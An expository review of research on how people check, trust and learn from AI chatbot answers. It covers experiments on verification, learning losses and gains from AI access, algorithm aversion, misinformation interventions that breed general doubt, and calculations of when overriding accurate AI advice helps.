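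In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle inaccurate AI answers. They found that researchers often try to make people more sceptical, then measure only whether they rely on the answer. If reliance doesn't change, nobody can tell whether people never became sceptical, became sceptical but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

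Two of the experiments in the review come close to manipulating trust. In one, medical students who saw the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not. They had probably heard this before, so the warning may not have changed their trust. In the other, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. This fits the surveys in which general trust did not predict whether people said they thought critically.

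Changing how sure the AI sounds about a particular answer seems to have more effect. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". However, Kim and colleagues asked people whether they had used other sources and did not record whether they actually had.

Villavicencio and colleagues did record whether people checked the AI's answers. They randomly divided 192 people into four groups and gave each person eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The second saw each answer as a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a number showing how uncertain the AI was about each. The third saw a single uncertainty number for the whole answer, and the fourth saw uncertain words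 shaded.

| Measure | Answer alone | Diagram of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Confidence in the AI (out of 5) | 3.58 | 3.44 |

The diagram caused people to check less, but it did not detectably increase their confidence in the AI, increase their agreement with it or worsen their performance. People may have seen the diagram as a substitute for their own checking. So people who check little don't necessarily have high confidence in the AI, and more checking doesn't always produce better answers, at least on questions this hard.

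Two of these results are less reliable than they look. Elsewhere in the paper, people with the diagram clicked links for 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%. A later exploratory analysis also gives different averages for confidence in the AI, 3.52 with the diagram and 3.24 without it. If those averages are right, people with the diagram were more confident in the AI and checked less, as the usual explanation predicts. The figures for web searches also vary a little, but they are always lower with the diagram.

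Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, randomly assigned 199 people to a warm, friendly chatbot or a neutral one, and used a browser extension to record which websites they visited. The questions were factual, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. People agreed with more wrong answers from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one, and the random assignment means that its tone caused the difference.

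Checking depended mainly on the person. Some people checked everything and others nothing, which fits the idea that checking is a routine. People's prior trust in chatbots predicted checking better than the properties of the answers did. This is better evidence than a survey can offer, because the researchers recorded the checking themselves. But they did not assign trust at random, so people who trust chatbots could differ in other ways that make them check less.

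### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether confidence in a chatbot reduces checking by telling a random half of the participants that it had scored 95% on a test and the other half that it had scored 70%. Both statements could be true if the scores came from two real tests, one easy and one hard. Everyone would then get the same questions and the same chatbot answers, some of them wrong, so the difficulty of the questions could not explain any difference in checking between the groups.

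The researchers would ask participants for their own answer to each question before showing them the chatbot's. They would then log every source participants opened and every calculation they made, and ask some to think aloud, because a person can examine an answer without clicking on anything. They would also ask how confident participants were in the chatbot, to check that the two scores had changed their confidence. If the 95% group checked less, confidence would be the likely cause. The researchers could then see whether that group skipped mostly the checks on right answers, which would do little harm, or also those on wrong ones.

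The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in checking from 60% to 50%, if each person answered one question. It would need fewer people if each answered several.

Testing whether AI use does lasting harm to critical thinking would require a longer experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend several months using AI as they like, using it only after writing down their own answer, or working without it. Everyone would take a reasoning test at the start and a different one, without AI, some weeks after the end. The markers would not know which group each person had been in.

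## Do learners who question AI learn more than those who accept its answers?

Learners who ask AI to explain things tend to do better than those who take finished answers from it. But in most of these comparisons the learners chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have known or cared more from the start. Randomised experiments give firmer evidence on a different question, whether access to a chatbot helps or harms learning. Two of the best known found that people with a chatbot learned less, and a more recent one found that they learned more.

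### French pupils and ChatGPT

In *The Illusion of Understanding* (2025, revised March 2026), Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues studied how 63 French pupils aged 14 to 15 used ChatGPT 3.5 on science problems. Each pupil had an hour for six problems, each with a suggested prompt to type into the chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the prompt was efficient, with a clear goal and enough context, or inefficient, meaning vague or superficial. For a problem about why ice floats, an efficient prompt might ask how freezing changes the density of water, and an inefficient one might ask what ice is.

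Pupils first judged the suggested prompt. They could then use it or write their own, and ask as many questions as they liked. They rated each of ChatGPT's answers as no help (1), general or incomplete (2), or the useful information they needed (3). Finally, they explained the science in their own words in up to three sentences.

The researchers sorted ChatGPT's answers into high-level ones, which were clear and helped pupils understand a mechanism, and low-level ones, which were vague, isolated or circular. Efficient prompts led to high-level answers 84.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for inefficient prompts. The pupils' own prompts did only slightly better than the inefficient ones, at 38.9%.

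The pupils could hardly tell the two kinds of answer apart. They gave a 2 or a 3 to 75.9% of the high-level answers and to 71.4% of the low-level ones. If we count those ratings as acceptance, the pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.14 and a c of about −0.63, so pupils leaned towards accepting answers of either kind. However, they probably misjudged fewer than 71.4% of the low-level answers, because a rating of 2 means "general or incomplete", which fairly describes many of them. The share of low-level answers that got a 3 would be a better measure, but the researchers do not report it.

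Pupils also rarely asked a second question. Only 22 of the 400 questions they sent were follow-ups, and these came from 14 pupils, so in at least 94% of cases a pupil stopped after one answer. (Abdelghani and colleagues also say that pupils followed up 31.8% of the answers they had found unsatisfactory. This figure may be a mistake, because it equals 7 out of 22, the share of follow-ups that came after an inefficient prompt.) Even when pupils judged a suggested prompt to be poor, they used it 75.9% of the time.

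### How strong is the case for "healthy scepticism"?

Abdelghani and colleagues conclude that metacognition and healthy scepticism seem to protect pupils. They base this on several links between questionnaires, which pupils filled in beforehand, and what pupils then did:

- Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling efficient prompts from inefficient ones (a correlation of −0.49) and worse at judging answers (a regression coefficient of −0.30).
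- Pupils who said they were better at regulating their own learning, a part of metacognition, were better at judging prompts (0.30).
- Pupils who considered AI less fair, less useful or more effort to use asked more follow-up questions (coefficients of −0.33, −0.26 and 0.30).

The last result comes closest to showing a benefit of scepticism, because it concerns pupils who pressed the chatbot further. It is also the weakest, since it rests on 22 questions and two of its three p-values are almost exactly 0.05. The researchers could also compare nine measures (six scales about AI, two about metacognition and one rating of prior knowledge) with three kinds of behaviour, and one or two of those 27 possible links would look significant by chance.

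The correlation of −0.49 is much less likely to be due to chance. With 63 pupils, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to −0.28. But the correlation concerns how pupils judged the researchers' prompts, not ChatGPT's answers, and a pupil can dislike AI without questioning its answers. The questionnaire also measured trust in AI, and the researchers report no significant link between trust and any of the three behaviours.

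The interval for metacognition is wider, from about 0.06 to 0.51, so the true link could be anywhere from almost nothing to quite strong. Abdelghani and colleagues calculated that 63 pupils would give them a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. By the usual formula, they would need about 112 pupils for that, and 63 would give them a chance of about 67%. In a follow-up workshop, questionnaire scores did not robustly predict behaviour.

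Pupils' success was more closely related to what they did with the answers. On average, they explained 51% of the problems well. They did better if they received more high-level answers, were better at recognising them, and asked a follow-up question after a low-level one. Pupils who questioned the AI therefore tended to do better, but this doesn't show that they learned more. They wrote their explanations straight after talking to ChatGPT, so a pupil who received a good answer and reworded it would score well. Nobody tested what pupils could explain the next day without ChatGPT.

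### Better essays without more knowledge

*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) is about the difference between performance, which is how well people do a task with the tool, and learning, which is what they know or can do afterwards. It discusses an experiment from *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), by Fan and colleagues. They randomly assigned 117 university students who were writing an essay to groups with different kinds of help, including ChatGPT and a human expert. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most, but they did not gain significantly more knowledge of the topic and were not significantly better at applying it elsewhere.

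The ChatGPT group also evaluated their work less and did less orientation, which means working out what a task requires. Fan and colleagues call this potential metacognitive laziness, which they define as depending on AI to do the monitoring that learners should do themselves.

Because the researchers assigned the help at random, we can attribute the difference in behaviour to ChatGPT. But the students with ChatGPT learned about as much as the others, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluating less reduced their learning. With 117 people split into several groups, it could also have missed a moderate loss or gain. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* summarises the experiment as evidence that frequent use fosters metacognitive laziness. The design doesn't support that claim, because the researchers varied who had ChatGPT, not how often people used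 it.

### School mathematics with and without safeguards

The clearest evidence of a loss comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). It reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Türkiye in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised problems on it, then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

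The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with two safeguards: its hidden instructions contained the correct solution and common mistakes, and they told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

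| Practice with | Average practice score | Average exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The widely quoted 17% drop in exam scores for GPT Base is relative to the score of students without AI. The absolute drop is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 10. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm. GPT Tutor also more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it scored about the same on the exam as students with a textbook.

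GPT Base could have harmed learning by misleading students or by letting them skip the work. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes how the researchers tried to find out which had happened. They asked GPT Base each of 57 practice problems ten times. It was right only 51% of the time and made reasoning errors 42% of the time. If these errors had misled students, exam scores should have fallen most on the problems where GPT Base reasoned badly, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Reasoning and arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores by similar amounts, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a crutch and copied from it.

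Copying was probably the main problem, but the study's own model suggests that the chatbot's errors may also have contributed. If we put GPT Base's average error rates into the model, we get an exam loss of about 5.5 points, of which about 3.5 would remain if the chatbot had always been right. Neither part is statistically significant alone, so the split is uncertain. The split matters because current chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. They would mislead fewer students, but a student who copies a correct solution still misses the practice.

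Comparing GPT Base with no AI shows the effect of having a chatbot, while comparing it with GPT Tutor comes closer to showing the effect of how students use one. Both comparisons are randomised. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and more of them tried a solution or asked for help instead of the answer. But GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions, which made it more reliable, and withheld them, which gave students less to copy, so we can't tell how much each safeguard contributed. Neither safeguard involved telling students to doubt the AI.

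Students who used GPT Base lost the most from the chatbot but did not think they had learned less than the others. Those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Learners who wait until they feel that AI is hurting their learning may therefore wait too long.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 adults who programmed regularly in Python as they learned Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Participants did two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write all the code, and everyone could search the web. Tamkin works at the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

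Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the maximum, although the paper gives 17%. The gap is large, at 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Anthropic describes the lower scores as a statistically significant decrease in mastery. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

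The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining faults in code. The median participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median participant without it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by sorting out their own errors. If so, people who code with AI may not develop the debugging skills they need to supervise its work.

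These results are about the effect of having the assistant. Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to study how people used it, and sorted the users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
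| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly as much as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so these averages can't show that it does no harm when people ask it to explain things. Suppose that, however they used the assistant, 40 programmers who already understand the basics would score 80% and 40 others would score 40%. If 30 of the first group ask for explanations and only 10 of the second group do, those who ask will average 70% and the rest 50%, even though asking made no difference.

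Something like this is quite likely here. A programmer needs some understanding to ask a good question about a concept, and the seven who asked only about concepts also fixed their own errors. The groups are also tiny, and the one with the best average has only two people.

The third row suggests that some ways of questioning an AI answer teach very little. One participant asked the assistant "Does that look right?" and was ready to move on if it said yes. People who relied on the assistant for this kind of checking had the lowest scores and took the longest. They may have been struggling already, and four people are too few to settle the matter. Still, a learner who asks the AI to check its own work lets it make the judgements she needs to practise making herself.

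### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect of having AI. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on that topic. A randomly chosen half could use any generative AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o already open. The rest could use only sources such as Google and Wikipedia.

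On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations, p = 0.034) than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 5.1 points higher on a second test. These gains are the effect of being allowed to use ChatGPT, and only about two thirds of the students with permission used it. The first test had just five questions. Students who had been allowed AI were also more likely to break its rules, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

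The results may differ from those at the Turkish school because the AI replaced different work. Students learn mathematics largely by solving problems, so they learn less when a chatbot solves the problems for them. At Middlebury, students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Writing an essay can also teach people a lot, but reading may have prepared them better for a test of facts and concepts.

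Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they used ChatGPT. They classified 49% of the users as working with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and 32% as having it do the work, mainly by drafting the essay. The first group kept their gains on the test a week later. The second group wrote better essays while they had AI, but lost this advantage when they wrote without it.

Random assignment made the students with AI, as a whole, comparable to the students without it, but it did not do this for the explainers and the drafters separately. Some students in the control group would also have used ChatGPT for explanations if allowed, but nobody knows which ones, so the explainers have no matching group. The explainers may have been more interested in the topic, and would then have remembered more of it anyway.

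### What 52 studies say about explanations and answers

The experiment that found a loss and the one that found a gain matter more because there are relatively few others. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their review of generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their repository, only 52 (about 3%) met their standard for testing cause and effect, and 42 of those concerned tools for students. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and none of the evidence shows whether gains last over the long term.

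The 52 are not a complete count. The repository contains mainly preprints, and the researchers screened papers with an AI model before people read them, so some good studies may be missing.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than students who use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Two studies suggest that producing work with AI can reduce learning. In one, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have learned less simply because they studied for less time.

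The other study covered 3.2 million interactions with an online mathematics platform in the United States. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on text-based practice problems than on problems with graphs, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the text problems correctly then fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The study was observational, but the comparison with graph problems rules out many other explanations, such as a general decline in effort.

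The results for AI as a source of explanations are mixed. In Sierra Leone, a randomised trial with 1,423 pupils compared standard mathematics teaching with teaching that included guided AI sessions in half of the lessons. After eight weeks, pupils with the AI sessions scored 0.258 standard deviations higher. In the United States, 6,997 pupils practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The tutor produced no overall improvement on a later test.

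A few experiments randomly varied what the AI provided, so learners did not choose for themselves. Among 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain, those whose chatbot showed its reasoning step by step did better than those who got only the solution. Among 199 American college students, those who immediately got the right answer with an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. The second result seems to conflict with the one from Türkiye, where the chatbot that withheld answers was better for learning. In Türkiye, however, GPT Base was wrong about half the time, and its users often asked only for the answer. An immediate answer may do little harm if a correct explanation comes with it and the student reads it.

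Even these experiments do not test whether learners benefit from questioning AI, because a student can read a long explanation and believe every word. The most relevant result in the review comes from 179 American undergraduates, mostly engineers, who studied machine learning for three days. Students with access to ChatGPT learned more than those without it. Among those with access, those who were better at prompting it and at filtering and verifying its output gained the most. Grades and prior knowledge made no difference to the gain, which makes it less likely that the careful users were just the stronger students. But the researchers did not assign that skill at random either, and they measured verifying together with prompting, so the students may have gained from asking better questions rather than from doubting the answers.

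## Is scepticism toward AI healthy, and how much of it?

People who recommend scepticism toward AI have at least three reasons. AI makes mistakes that are hard to notice in fluent prose, checking its output gives people practice in critical thinking, and a system may serve someone other than its user. Only the first reason weakens as AI gets more accurate. But scepticism can also lead people to dismiss what is true. They already reject a lot of correct advice, and several attempts to make the public warier of misinformation also made people warier of accurate information.

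### Three arguments for doubt

The most familiar argument for scepticism is that AI makes mistakes. Ithaka S+R's *The Value of Skepticism in the Age of AI*, a post about a programme for university teachers, explains that a language model predicts which word is likely to come next, which is different from knowing something. An answer can therefore sound confident and be wrong. One teacher in the programme compared this with the rise of Wikipedia, when students had to learn that not everything online was authoritative. The post recommends thinking of AI as a "fallible collaborator" whose claims students should question and verify.

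Besides being fluent, chatbots use the same tone for every subject, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. Someone who asks about Roman history and then about mixing two medicines gets two equally confident answers, even if the AI is much less reliable on one of them.

Students who ask AI for an answer miss the practice of working it out, even when the answer is right. Stephanie Smith Budhai and Marie Heath, who wrote a book about AI in schools, discuss this loss of practice in Harvard Gazette's *‘Deskilling’ is bad. This is worse* (2026). Budhai says some students can't write a topic sentence because they ask AI for it. She calls this "never-skilling" and thinks it is worse than deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had.

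In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged claims with the help of a chatbot that consistently corrected their mistakes, and they became much more accurate while they had it. But their accuracy when they worked without it straight afterwards fell steadily over the four weeks of the study. The paper attributes part of the fall to short-term dependence or tiredness, so it doesn't show that people permanently lost a skill. The chatbot's errors probably don't explain the fall, since it was mostly right.

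*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate customers' future illnesses and raises premiums for those at high risk. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. The paper argues that a customer could still be right to distrust the system, even if it never overestimates risks, because the insurer would make more money if it did. She may also distrust it because she has no way to see how it works, or because she believes that no machine should make such a decision.

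They challenge the assumption that people should trust any system that meets a list of requirements for trustworthy AI. They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. To explain why the setting matters, they borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which is possible damage from one's own decision, and danger, which is possible damage from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it relies on the scores, whereas the customer, who had no say, faces a danger. Luhmann connected trust only with risk, so on this view it makes little sense to ask the customer to trust the system.

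The insurance example fits most chatbot users less well, because they chose their tool. But chatbot owners can also have interests that conflict with their users' interests. If a shopper asks an electronics shop's chatbot which laptop to buy, the answer may be true but cover only the laptops the shop most wants to sell.

The three arguments therefore justify doubt about different things. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that the car in the speed problem averages 48 km/h. The argument from errors gives her a reason to check the answer, but no reason to doubt it afterwards. The argument from practice is a reason to work the problem out herself even if she were certain that the chatbot was right, so it supports effort rather than doubt. The argument from interests might lead her to ask why her school bought this chatbot and what the company does with the record of her mistakes, which she can't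 find out by checking the answer.

Some problems with AI output show up only when people compare answers. Budhai and Heath asked AI for reading lists for Black and white high-school students, and the books for Black students were disproportionately about crime and poverty. A student who checked every title on her own list might have found each one sensible, because the bias was in the difference between the lists.

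### Good advice that people reject

Psychologists were worrying about people who trust machines too little well before ChatGPT. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how well business students had done, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. One group first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

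The model was the better choice. In the first study, relying on it would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. This happened in all four studies that made the comparison, including two about air travel in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Even participants who had seen the model outperform the human chose it less often, although in one of the four studies that result could have been due to chance.

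Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Seeing humans make forecasting mistakes didn't consistently lower confidence in human forecasts, although the humans made larger mistakes than the model.

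In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers, but most participants never learned that it had misled them. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true results, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The same person could follow a dozen errors she doesn't notice and then give up on the chatbot after catching it inventing a book.

People do not dislike algorithms in general, either. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, though it also cites studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan (2025), suggests that people tend to prefer AI if they consider it more capable than humans and the task needs no personal touch, as in forecasting a product's sales. They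 tend to avoid it if they consider it less capable. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They add that this aversion varies with context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

Those studies mostly concern whether people want AI's help. Rejecting the help once they have it can make their decisions worse, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, correcting a mistake in 9.7% and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 20.8%. They were right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points less than if they had accepted all the advice.

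These people had some idea of when to object, since they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But there was three times as much right advice as wrong advice, so to do as well as if they had accepted all of it, they would have had to override wrong advice at three times the rate of right advice. Their rate was only 1.4 times as high. When an AI is usually right, people with a weak ability to spot its errors can easily do worse by overriding it than by always accepting its advice.

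Students also sometimes reject good advice from AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations that 182 students had with ChatGPT-4 during science, mathematics and economics quizzes in autumn 2023. In 46 of them (14.6%), students ignored correct suggestions and gave a wrong answer. Distrust may be one reason, but the students had half an hour with a tool that was new to many of them, and some may not have understood a suggestion well enough to use it.

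Expertise doesn't always protect people from relying too little on AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public answered questions about tutoring, some with suggestions from an AI. In three of the four formats used to display the suggestions, tutors were more likely than the public to be wrong when the AI was right. The two groups did about equally well without suggestions, so the tutors probably didn't know less but seem to have paid less attention to the AI. Yazan and colleagues point out that researchers have studied underreliance less than overreliance, although underreliance can do as much harm.

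### Who is able to check?

A person who checks an answer before rejecting it avoids much of this loss, but checking takes time and usually requires knowledge. Paaßen and colleagues argue that nobody can distrust one thing without trusting another, borrowing the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that we can doubt anything but not everything at once. A doctor can doubt an AI's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience with the disease. A computer scientist who knows no medicine might doubt the same diagnosis after noticing a flaw in the image the system analysed.

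A novice often has no knowledge of her own to rely on instead of the AI's answer. If she knows no chemistry, she can ask her teacher or compare a chatbot's explanation with a textbook, which means trusting the textbook. Without either, she can doubt the chatbot but won't know which of its answers to reject. Speed problems are unusual because anyone who can divide can check them.

Paaßen and colleagues also concede that many people can't act on their distrust. An employer may require staff to follow a system's results, and a person applying for welfare may have to accept its use. Teaching these people scepticism would only make them uneasy about something they can't change. In such cases, the researchers think institutions and regulators will have to take much of the responsibility.

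The psychologist Ruth Mayo calls a mindset of distrust a "double-edged sword". It leads people to consider alternatives and makes them harder to fool, but it also leads them to disbelieve correct information. Researchers trying to protect the public from false news have found both effects.

### Warnings about false news

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news and news coverage of misinformation. They showed these as social media posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, with a control group in each place. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, almost all the posts lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. New versions of the posts, which the researchers had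 written to avoid this side effect, did no better.

None of the effects were statistically significant in Hong Kong, and those in the United States had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again a week later. A single post probably doesn't make anyone a lasting sceptic. Still, Hoes and colleagues find the result worrying because people see far more true news than false, so a small loss of belief in true claims affects much more of what they read than a similar loss of belief in false ones.

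Other studies have found similar side effects. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024) reports that a lesson about health news made American adults more suspicious of accurate stories about cancer. Bad News is an online game that teaches players the tricks of fake news by having them produce it. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) describes a reanalysis of the game's results by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who used signal detection theory to separate discernment from a general lean towards doubt. In all but two cases, players became readier to call news false without getting better at telling true from false. In the largest dataset, with about 14,000 players, discernment did improve (by 0.17 standard deviations), but the shift towards doubt was more than twice as large (0.40).

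The evidence is mixed. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a recent meta-analysis in which warning people about manipulation in advance improved discernment overall. It also suggests that the extra doubt may partly come from the studies' design. For example, if most of the headlines in a test are false, people may sensibly become more suspicious of all of them.

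News readers may also differ from chatbot users in how much doubt they start with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, covers 194,438 people from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a gap of 1.12 standard deviations), and were slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (0.32). So they already leaned a little towards doubt. Shaw and Nave's participants leaned strongly towards acceptance, and a push towards doubt could have helped them because their chatbot was wrong half the time. Whether the same push would help with a more accurate chatbot depends on how accurate it is.

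### How accurate must a chatbot be to be worth having?

Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a rough answer for their puzzles. People solved 45.8% of them alone, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right a share *a* of the time, the expected accuracy of people with access is

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 31.5 + 39.5*a*

This equals 45.8 when *a* is about 0.36. So people would do slightly better with a chatbot that is wrong on six puzzles out of ten than with none. At *a* = 0.5 they would solve about 51% of the puzzles, and at *a* = 0.95 about 69%. Sampling error alone could put the break-even point anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.46.

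The accuracy a chatbot needs for its users to break even is low because a right answer helped more (25.2 points) than a wrong one hurt (14.3 points). Wrong answers hurt less because people rejected some of them and would have missed many of those puzzles anyway. A person who copied every answer would need a chatbot that is right at least 45.8% of the time.

The calculation assumes that people would rely on the chatbot in the same way however accurate it was, but they might not. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who learned the right answer after each question matched their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. If people relied more on better chatbots and less on worse ones, access to either the most or the least accurate chatbots would give better results than the formula predicts.

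People might also grow careless with a chatbot that is nearly always right. If it were 95% accurate and they stopped catching any of its errors, the formula implies that they would lose 31.5 points on 5% of the puzzles, or about 1.6 points overall. They lose far more by not consulting it. Copying its every answer would give them 95%, compared with the 69% that the formula predicts, and most of that gap comes from puzzles on which they never asked for its answer.

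The formula also assumes that the chatbot's mistakes are spread evenly across the puzzles, whereas real chatbots make more mistakes on hard questions. And it counts only right answers, so it leaves out what people learn by solving a puzzle themselves and how much a mistake would harm them outside the laboratory.

### What changes as AI makes fewer mistakes?

The error rate of chatbots in 2026 depends heavily on the model and the question. GPT-5.5, for example, did far better on Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions than the model in their experiments. Current models also make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so someone who formed her opinion of chatbots then is probably too sceptical of their answers in that subject.

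The table shows how the value of doubt changes as accuracy rises. The second column uses the formula. The fourth shows how many times as likely a person must be to override wrong advice as right advice for overriding to do more good than harm on yes-or-no questions. The last column assumes that a check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors.

| AI is right | Accuracy with access | Accuracy if people copied everything | Override ratio needed | Checking time per error found |
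|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 50% | 1 | 7.5 minutes |
| 75% | 61% | 75% | 3 | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 69% | 95% | 19 | 75 minutes |
| 99% | 71% | 99% | 99 | 6 hours 15 minutes |

When an AI is highly accurate, even a learner with good judgement may do worse by overriding some of its answers than by accepting them all. Consider again the discerning learner who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. She overrides wrong answers seven times as readily as right ones, which helps when the AI is right 80% of the time. If it's right 95% of the time, she gets only 89% of yes-or-no questions right and would do better to accept everything. She should override a tool this accurate only when she has strong evidence, such as a sum that doesn't work out, and not because an answer feels wrong.

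As chatbots become more accurate, errors therefore become a weaker reason to be sceptical of any single answer. Spending six hours on checking to find one error makes sense for doses of medicine but not for dinner recipes. But people who ask more questions get more wrong answers. Someone who asks 20 questions a day of a chatbot that is right 99% of the time gets a wrong answer every five days on average, as often as someone who asks one question a day of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time.

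Rare errors may also be harder to notice, since a long run of right answers discourages checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks of automated advice when they have a lot on their minds. The remaining errors may also occur mostly on hard questions, which users are least able to judge.

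A tool that is accurate on average can be much less accurate on hard questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 of 950 easy questions wrong and 9 of 50 hard ones. It's right 99% of the time overall but only 82% of the time on the hard questions. A person who can tell which questions are hard could check just those 50 and still have a chance of catching nine of the ten errors. So people who know where a tool tends to fail can save most of the time that checking takes.

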